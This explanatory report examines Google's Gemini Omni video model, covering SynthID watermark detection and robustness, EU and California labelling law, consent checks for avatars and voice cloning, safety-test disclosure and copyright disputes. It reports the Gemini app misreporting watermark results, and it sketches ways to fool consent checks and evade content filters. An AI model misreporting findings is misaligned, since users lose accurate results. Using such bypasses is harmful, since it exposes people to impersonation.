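In late November, Google DeepMind's Omni page still described checks in Chrome and Search as "coming soon", but *Google SynthID* presents them as available. The Omni page is probably out of date, since Google had listed both Chrome and Search in its May launch post.

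The Gemini app has sometimes given confusing answers. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked it about a doctored White House photograph that showed someone crying. Gemini's first answer was that the picture contained signs of Google's AI tools, but its later answers were inconsistent. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) then found that Gemini could mix up the results for different files in the same chat. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed this problem.

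The chatbot may have misreported what the detector found in these cases, so they don't show that the watermark failed. The SynthID Detector avoids the risk of misreporting by giving one of two standard results, "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected".

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if marked clips are rare. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people check a million clips, of which 1% carry a SynthID mark. The detector finds 95% of the marked clips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

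| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Not marked | 990 | 989,010 | 990,000 |
| **Total** | **10,490** | **989,510** | **1,000,000** |

The share of flags that are right is

9,500 ÷ 10,490 = 91%

So about one flag in eleven is wrong, although the detector makes a mistake on only one unmarked clip in a thousand.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common marked clips are. If they made up 0.1% of the million clips instead of 1%, the detector would correctly flag 950 clips and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. Marked clips may be about this rare on a platform that scans every upload. They are probably more common among the suspicious clips a journalist checks, so more of the flags would be right.

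Finding more of the marked clips would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the detector in the first example found 99.7% of the marked clips, that share would still be 91%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share to 99%.

A correct flag also does not show how much of the clip AI made. Google says a mark means its AI created or edited "all or part" of the file. If someone used Omni to brighten the room in a real video, that video could get the same result as a fully generated one.

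### Why a missing mark proves little

If another 3% of the million clips came from AI models that don't use SynthID, 4% of all the clips would be AI-made. The unflagged clips would include the 500 that the detector missed and nearly all of the 30,000 it could not recognise. A clean result would therefore lower the chance that a clip is AI-made only from 4% to about 3.1%.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports two main explanations from Google's FAQ for why the detector may find no SynthID watermark in AI-made media. Either the model that made the file doesn't add the watermark, or heavy editing has damaged it. A small AI edit may also leave too little signal to detect.

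Google AI may have created or edited a file even if Gemini finds no mark in it. On its help page for the Gemini app, Google acknowledges that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations, but earlier on the same page it tells users that if Gemini finds no mark, Google AI didn't create or edit the file.

### How well the mark survives

The best published figures are for images and come from Google DeepMind. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for partner companies, with the detector set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images. Rijo reports that the detector found 99.72% of marked images under worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method.

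These figures are less useful for judging Omni clips or Gemini's voices. A video gives a detector many frames to examine, which should help, but social media sites often compress video heavily. Phone lines remove part of a sound's frequency range. Google gives no accuracy rates for either case in the detector's FAQ.

Deliberate attacks are harder to resist than everyday editing. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They also had to consider forgery, in which an attacker adds a mark to media that shouldn't have one.

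Outside research supports their caution. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without ruining the content. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks and found that none survived every kind of distortion.

People online have released tools that they say remove Google's SynthID watermark, according to EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's news service. Google denies that any of them work, the technology site Ars Technica reported in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*. In July 2026, the site took a favourable view of the watermark's durability in *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break, but it doesn't solve AI misinformation*.

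### Objections and replies

One objection is that the public has to rely on Google's own detector. Outsiders can test individual files, but the ban on bulk checks makes it hard for them to measure error rates. Google has a security reason for the ban, because unlimited access would let attackers test many altered files until one escaped detection. Google could still let independent researchers run large tests under supervision.

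A bigger problem is that many AI models never add the mark. When Google first announced the detector, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) wrote in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that its main drawback was its focus on Google's own AI services. Google has since signed up OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao, ElevenLabs and Apple. But in October the website recognised marks from four companies, and ElevenLabs, whose voices compete with Gemini's, was not one of them.

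ByteDance, Kuaishou, MiniMax and Alibaba, Omni's main Chinese rivals, were not either. China has required AI companies to label their output since September 2025, partly through metadata, but Google's detector checks only for SynthID. Anyone can also download an open model and run it without adding a watermark.

Content Credentials could close part of this gap because they are an open standard, but they are useful only if websites keep them and show them to users. Meta plans to add labels on Instagram to camera footage that has Content Credentials, according to daily.dev's summary of a Google announcement. These labels could help people recognise genuine footage, which a watermark for AI-made media can't do. A file with both a watermark and Content Credentials may also keep the watermark after it loses its metadata.

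### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and gave existing systems more time to comply.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Google released the original Omni Flash in May, so it had the extra four months. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 came out after 2 August and did not get the extra time if they count as new systems. Since 2 December, Google has had to mark the output of all these versions. Companies don't have to go back and mark media that was in circulation before 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt.

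Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For a company as large as Google, 3% of turnover is far more than €15 million.

The European Commission published a voluntary code in June to help companies show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to combine several kinds of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A watermark alone would fall short of the code, so it matters whether Omni clips from the API also have Content Credentials.

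Google announced on 24 July that it was signing the EU's code of practice, and warned that too many overlapping labels could confuse people (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, 2026). Nearly 200 organisations, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed by the end of July, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026).

Article 50 has separate rules for the people and companies that use these systems. An advertiser who makes a deepfake with Omni must disclose that it is artificial, and Google's invisible watermark doesn't meet this requirement. Article 50 also requires voice agents to be designed so that callers know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. This rule covers live calls, where a watermark is of little use.

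### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Act covers images, video and audio, and it requires Google to

- provide a free tool with which people can check whether its AI made or altered a file;
- let users add a visible or audible label to what they make;
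- include a hidden label that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link.

Content Credentials could carry all of that information. A yes-or-no watermark couldn't, but a watermark whose payload holds an identifier could link to the full record. Companies that license their models must contractually require licensees to keep the hidden label working. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

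The Act says labels must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically possible. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested whether three methods for watermarking text, including a version of SynthID, are reliable enough for courts, and found them inadequate by American standards for evidence. The results don't show whether watermarks in video or speech would do better.

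The 2025 amendment also deals with lost metadata. From 1 January 2027, large social media sites and search engines will have to show users the origin information they find in files, and they may not knowingly remove it. YouTube and Google Search are both large enough to be covered.

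## Rules on faces, voices and copyrighted material

Watermarks and labels help only after a clip is made. Google also limits what people can make with its models, most strictly for clips and recordings that imitate a real person.

### Avatars

Omni users can create an avatar, a stored digital version of themselves, and generate videos with their own likeness and voice. Google DeepMind's Nicole Brichtova said at the launch that users must first record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026).

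The recording makes it harder to build an avatar from footage of someone else, because an old interview or holiday video is unlikely to show its subject reading out the right numbers. If the system asked for six random digits each time, an earlier recording of someone reading six random digits would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. Brichtova's description doesn't specify whether the numbers change. If they don't, someone could reuse a successful recording.

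Random digits are not a complete defence either. An attacker with a recording of someone saying each of the ten digits could splice together any series, although the joins might show in the lip movements. Software that swaps faces and voices in real time would leave no joins. A scammer could also ask a victim on a video call to read out a "verification code" and record the answer, which would show a real person who was present but hadn't agreed to an avatar.

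Google reportedly restricted avatars at first to adults using English, and did not offer them in the European Economic Area. Google offered avatars in its launch post and withheld speech editing, although the headline of The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* described the avatar mode as "held back".

### Pictures of other people

The numbers protect people only against misuse of the avatar feature. Someone who wants a video of a colleague can instead upload a photograph as an ordinary reference, which doesn't require the colleague to record anything.

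In its guide to version 1.1, Google told developers that they could not upload or edit images of "certain recognizable people", but did not name those people. A block like this works only if the system recognises the face, so it protects famous people much better than private individuals. In the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, developers also can't upload or edit images of minors.

The block can also stop legitimate work. One developer reported having a licence to use a musical artist's likeness, but Omni rejected a request that included the artist's picture before generation started, with a message about "prominent individuals". The developer asked Google whether a licence made any difference.

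For everyone else, the main protection is Google's usage policy, which bans sexually explicit, hateful and misleading uses, among others. The policy lets Google close an offender's account, but it doesn't prevent someone from making an offending video in the first place.

In the API, a reference clip can supply a stranger's face but not their voice, which offers some further protection. However, Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts*, the text of the Omni product page, advertises a feature in which the user films a performance and uploads a picture of a character, who then matches the user's movements and dialogue. If the picture shows a real person, that person could appear to give the user's speech, and a viewer who has never heard them speak wouldn't know the voice was wrong.

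### Why Google withheld speech editing

Omni can change what people say in existing videos. Google DeepMind disclosed this in the May model card and said it was restricting the ability while it worked out how to offer it "safely and responsibly". It did not say which harms it had in mind.

Even a small edit to real footage can be dangerous. Suppose a mayor says in a televised interview, "I did not take the money." Removing "not" reverses the meaning, while the studio, the interviewer and the mayor's face remain real. Anyone who checks whether the interview took place will find that it did. A fully generated interview would be easier to disprove because no broadcast would match it.

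The restriction seems to apply mainly to voices. In the launch post, Google said it was still testing changes to "audio and speech", but one example in the post added harp notes to a video of someone touching fern leaves.

Version 1.1 kept the restriction, and Google's guide to it explains how the rule works in practice:

- Developers can't edit a voice in a video.
- They can't extend an uploaded video of someone talking so that the person says more. They can extend it if the person stays silent or the prompt adds no dialogue.
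- They can add dialogue when they extend a clip that Omni generated earlier in the same series of requests.

Google therefore treats filmed people and generated people differently, but the boundary between them isn't entirely clear. If a developer uploads a real video and asks Omni to change the lighting, the result is both an edited recording and a generated clip. The guide doesn't settle whether the developer could then add dialogue to it.

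Nothing in the coverage of version 1.2 suggests that Google has lifted the restriction. Oberoi's list of improvements does not include the ability to change what someone says in an existing video. The new version's more natural speech would make that ability more dangerous if Google released it.

### Copying a voice with permission

Google has been less cautious with voices in the Audio family. By September, when the 3.8 text-to-speech models came out, developers could copy a voice from a 30-second sample, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*. Google extended voice replication to live conversation with Gemini 4 Live on 2 December, according to McNeal. A copied voice can now answer a caller without a script.

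Google requires developers to have the speaker's permission and verifies consent. Chirp 3, an earlier Google Cloud product, has one such check for custom voices. According to its documentation, the speaker must read a fixed statement that begins "I am the owner of this voice" and agrees to a synthetic copy. Google provides the statement in many languages. A voice copied from American English could also speak German, French, Spanish or Brazilian Portuguese, even if the speaker didn't know those languages.

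*Gemini 4 Live支持自定义音色吗，能不能复刻自己声音？* (赛博工位, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rules on copying voices with Gemini 4 Live. It describes a check of spoken consent and says that only "Tier 3" projects in the Gemini API can replicate voices. Google's tiers generally rise with a customer's spending, so this limit would exclude new and anonymous accounts. The article also says that consumers can't copy their own voices in the Gemini app. It carries a notice that AI wrote it, so its claims need confirmation.

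A fixed statement is in one way weaker than a series of numbers, because an attacker knows the wording in advance. With enough recordings of a victim, the attacker could use another company's software to synthesise the statement in the victim's voice, then submit the fake consent with a real sample. A check that only compares the two voices would find a match. A good check would also have to detect synthetic speech and should limit repeated attempts. If it wrongly accepted 1% of fakes, and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 39% chance of success.

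Withdrawing consent may also be difficult. Google's *Voice replication* describes two ways for developers to reuse a voice: a persistent ID or a "stateless" key that the developer keeps. With an ID, Google presumably stores the voice and could delete it. A developer may have copied a key, so a speaker who changes their mind may have to rely on the developer to stop using the voice.

### Where Google blocks voice copying

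Google blocks voice replication in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, in places including the UK, the EEA, India, Texas and Illinois. Keverenge doesn't give a reason, but Texas and Illinois have unusually strong laws on biometric data, which cover "voiceprints".

The 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get a written release before they collect a voiceprint, and a spoken statement might not count as one. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, but the penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle privacy claims, some of them over the collection of voiceprints and face geometry.

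Consent checks also don't cover a voice that merely resembles someone's. In early 2026 David Greene, a former presenter on the American broadcaster NPR, sued Google over the male voice in NotebookLM's Audio Overviews, which he believed imitated his own. Google called the claim baseless and said it had based the voice on a paid professional actor. The same dispute could arise over voices that developers create from a written description, since they don't need a voice sample or anyone's consent to do so.

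### Do the policies fit together?

| Feature | Whose likeness | Check | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni avatar | The user's face and voice | The user records a series of numbers | Consumers |
| Omni reference picture | Anyone's face, except some recognisable people's | Filters and usage policy | Consumers and developers |
| Changed speech in a filmed video | Anyone in the video | None, because Google has not released the feature | Nobody |
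| Voice replication | The voice of anyone who agrees | Consent verification | Developers |

At first sight, Google seems to forbid in one product what it sells in another. For example, it won't let Omni change what a mayor says in a video interview, but another product lets a developer with a copy of the mayor's voice generate any sentence in that voice. The developer can then add the sentence to the interview with ordinary editing software.

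Consent helps reconcile the two policies. People whose voices are copied have agreed to it, whereas people in existing footage usually don't know that someone is editing it. Avatars also require consent, and by that logic Google could safely let people change the speech in videos of their own avatars before offering the feature more widely.

Google's check can confirm that a speaker agreed to have their voice copied, but the speaker does not approve each sentence the copy later produces. An actor who agrees to record a company's phone menu, for example, might object to hearing the same voice in a political advertisement. Only a contract between the actor and the developer can limit how the copy is used.

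Reference pictures fit the principle least well. Google asks for proof of consent before it copies a voice but not before it animates an ordinary person's photograph. It may consider voices more dangerous because phone fraud needs only a voice, but a fake video can humiliate someone even if it shows only their face and doesn't copy their voice.

### What Google has disclosed about safety tests

In the May model card for Omni, Google DeepMind divided the risks in two: people who deliberately misuse the model, and harmful output from innocent requests. It listed four kinds of testing:

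| Test | Who or what carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Development evaluations | Software and human raters | During and after training |
| Human red teaming | Specialists from outside the development team, who try to make the model break the rules | Not stated |
| Automated red teaming | Software that generates attacks in large numbers | Not stated |
| Ethics and safety reviews | Not stated | Before release |

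The card gives no results for any of them. It omits how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded and what Google changed afterwards. In late November the product page still had the same list without results.

Google DeepMind's March card for the voice model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live describes evaluations and red teaming in almost the same words (Google DeepMind, 2026). It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for limitations and acceptable uses. Gemini 3 Pro is a general-purpose model that answers in text, so its card is a poor guide to problems specific to speech, such as imitating a voice or sounding like a bank employee.

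Google does publish some safety figures for other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* includes results from automated safety evaluations, though not from human evaluation or red teaming. It reports the results as changes from the previous model, which makes them hard to interpret. An improvement of two percentage points could mean that failures fell from 3% to 1% or from 30% to 28%.

The missing figures matter most for the filters that check Omni's prompts and finished videos. Suppose the prompt filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the video filter misses 20% of the harmful clips that reach it. If the misses are independent, 2% of harmful requests succeed:

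0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

But the filters' misses may not be independent. A request for a fake news report might look harmless as text and produce a video with nothing violent or sexual in it, so both filters could miss it for the same reason. In the worst case, the video filter would catch none of the clips that got past the prompt filter, and 10% of harmful requests would succeed. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer without Google's test results.

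### What outside testers found in related models

Tests of models related to Omni suggest that their filters are particularly weak at blocking misleading news. In June 2025, soon after the release of Veo 3, journalists at *TIME* magazine used it to make realistic videos of a crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple and an election worker shredding ballots. They published examples rather than a success rate, so their test doesn't show how often the filters failed.

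Google replied that it was committed to developing AI responsibly and had clear policies to protect users from harm. It used the same wording in its launch post for Omni nearly a year later. It also told *TIME* that it would add a visible watermark to Veo 3 videos.

In December 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims about subjects such as politics, health and well-known brands. The model produced an image for each one. If the claims were a random sample of false news, the true success rate would be 90% or higher, with 95% confidence. But NewsGuard chose the claims itself, so the figure applies only to claims of that kind.

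These results may not apply to Omni, which came out later and has a filter on finished videos. But the requests are hard for any filter to judge, because a picture of an election worker with a shredder could illustrate a novel, a training course or a false claim, and the model has no information about where the user will post it.

### Training on YouTube

The other dispute is about the people whose work Google used to build its models. In June 2025 Google confirmed to the broadcaster CNBC that it trained Gemini and Veo 3 on YouTube videos. The company said it used only a subset of them and honoured its agreements with creators and media companies. YouTube then had about 20 billion videos, and CNBC reported an estimate that 1% of them would come to 2.3 billion minutes of footage, or more than 4,000 years.

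Google hasn't named the sources of Omni's training videos, but it would be surprising if it had stopped using YouTube, its largest collection. But it doesn't let developers give Omni 1.1 a YouTube video as source material.

Google's strongest argument for using these videos is that people who upload to YouTube grant Google a broad licence to use them in connection with its business, including the right to reproduce them and make derivative works. Critics answer that most creators accepted those terms before video generators existed, and that creators can't realistically publish elsewhere. YouTube lets creators decide whether other companies may train on their videos, but that setting doesn't apply to Google.

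The licence also covers only what the uploader owns. A fan who uploads a scene from a Disney film has no right to license it, so Google can't rely on YouTube's terms for permission to train on it and needs a different defence.

In a competition investigation opened on 9 December 2025, the European Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators by using their work for AI without proper payment or a way to refuse. The Commission also noted that YouTube's rules bar rival AI developers from training on the same videos. Google replied that the complaint behind the case risked stifling innovation in a highly competitive market.

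### Disney's letter and what followed

On 10 December 2025 Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. Disney accused Google of infringing its copyrights on a massive scale, both by training on Disney's works and by letting users generate characters from films such as *Frozen*, *The Lion King* and *Star Wars*. Disney's lawyers compared Google's service to a "virtual vending machine" for Disney characters. They also objected that the Gemini logo on the images implied that Disney had approved them.

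The next day Disney announced a deal with OpenAI that included a licence for more than 200 characters in the video generator Sora. The deal strengthened Disney's position by showing that a company was willing to take a licence for what Google was providing without one.

Google said it had a long relationship with Disney and would continue to talk to the company. It defended training on public data from the open web and pointed to two tools that give rights holders control. Google-Extended lets a website refuse to have its pages used to train Gemini, and Content ID searches YouTube for copies of works that their owners have registered.

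Neither tool fully addresses Disney's complaint. Disney can use Google-Extended on its own websites, but not on the many other sites that show pictures of Elsa from *Frozen*. Content ID looks for matches with existing recordings, so it may miss a newly generated scene with Elsa.

Within days, YouTube had removed dozens of AI-generated videos of Disney characters. In early 2026, the trade publication Deadline reported that Gemini and Nano Banana had started refusing requests for Disney characters. These steps dealt with part of the complaint about output but didn't change what the models had learned.

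Blocking names may not be enough either. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that image and video models can produce famous characters even when the prompt doesn't name them. The words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario. A filter on finished videos could catch more of these cases, but it would have to distinguish Mario from other men in red caps.

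### The legal question

In the United States, the main defence for unlicensed training is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training is "transformative" because the model learns general patterns and doesn't republish the works. Rights holders reply that the model's output competes with the works it learned from.

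In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The same month, Judge Vince Chhabria, also a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that authors with better evidence would often win.

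Neither case closely matches Omni's situation. Both concerned language models trained on books, and the authors before Judge Alsup did not claim that users could get copies of their books from the model. Disney does make that kind of claim about its characters. A court could therefore accept that training on a film is fair use and still find that a clip of Elsa infringes Disney's copyright.

When Disney's letter arrived, Google was already defending a lawsuit over the training of Imagen, an older image model. A group of visual artists, including the photographer Jingna Zhang, had filed it in California in April 2024. Disney has also taken action against Omni's competitors. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in September 2025, and Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over Seedance 2.0 in February 2026.
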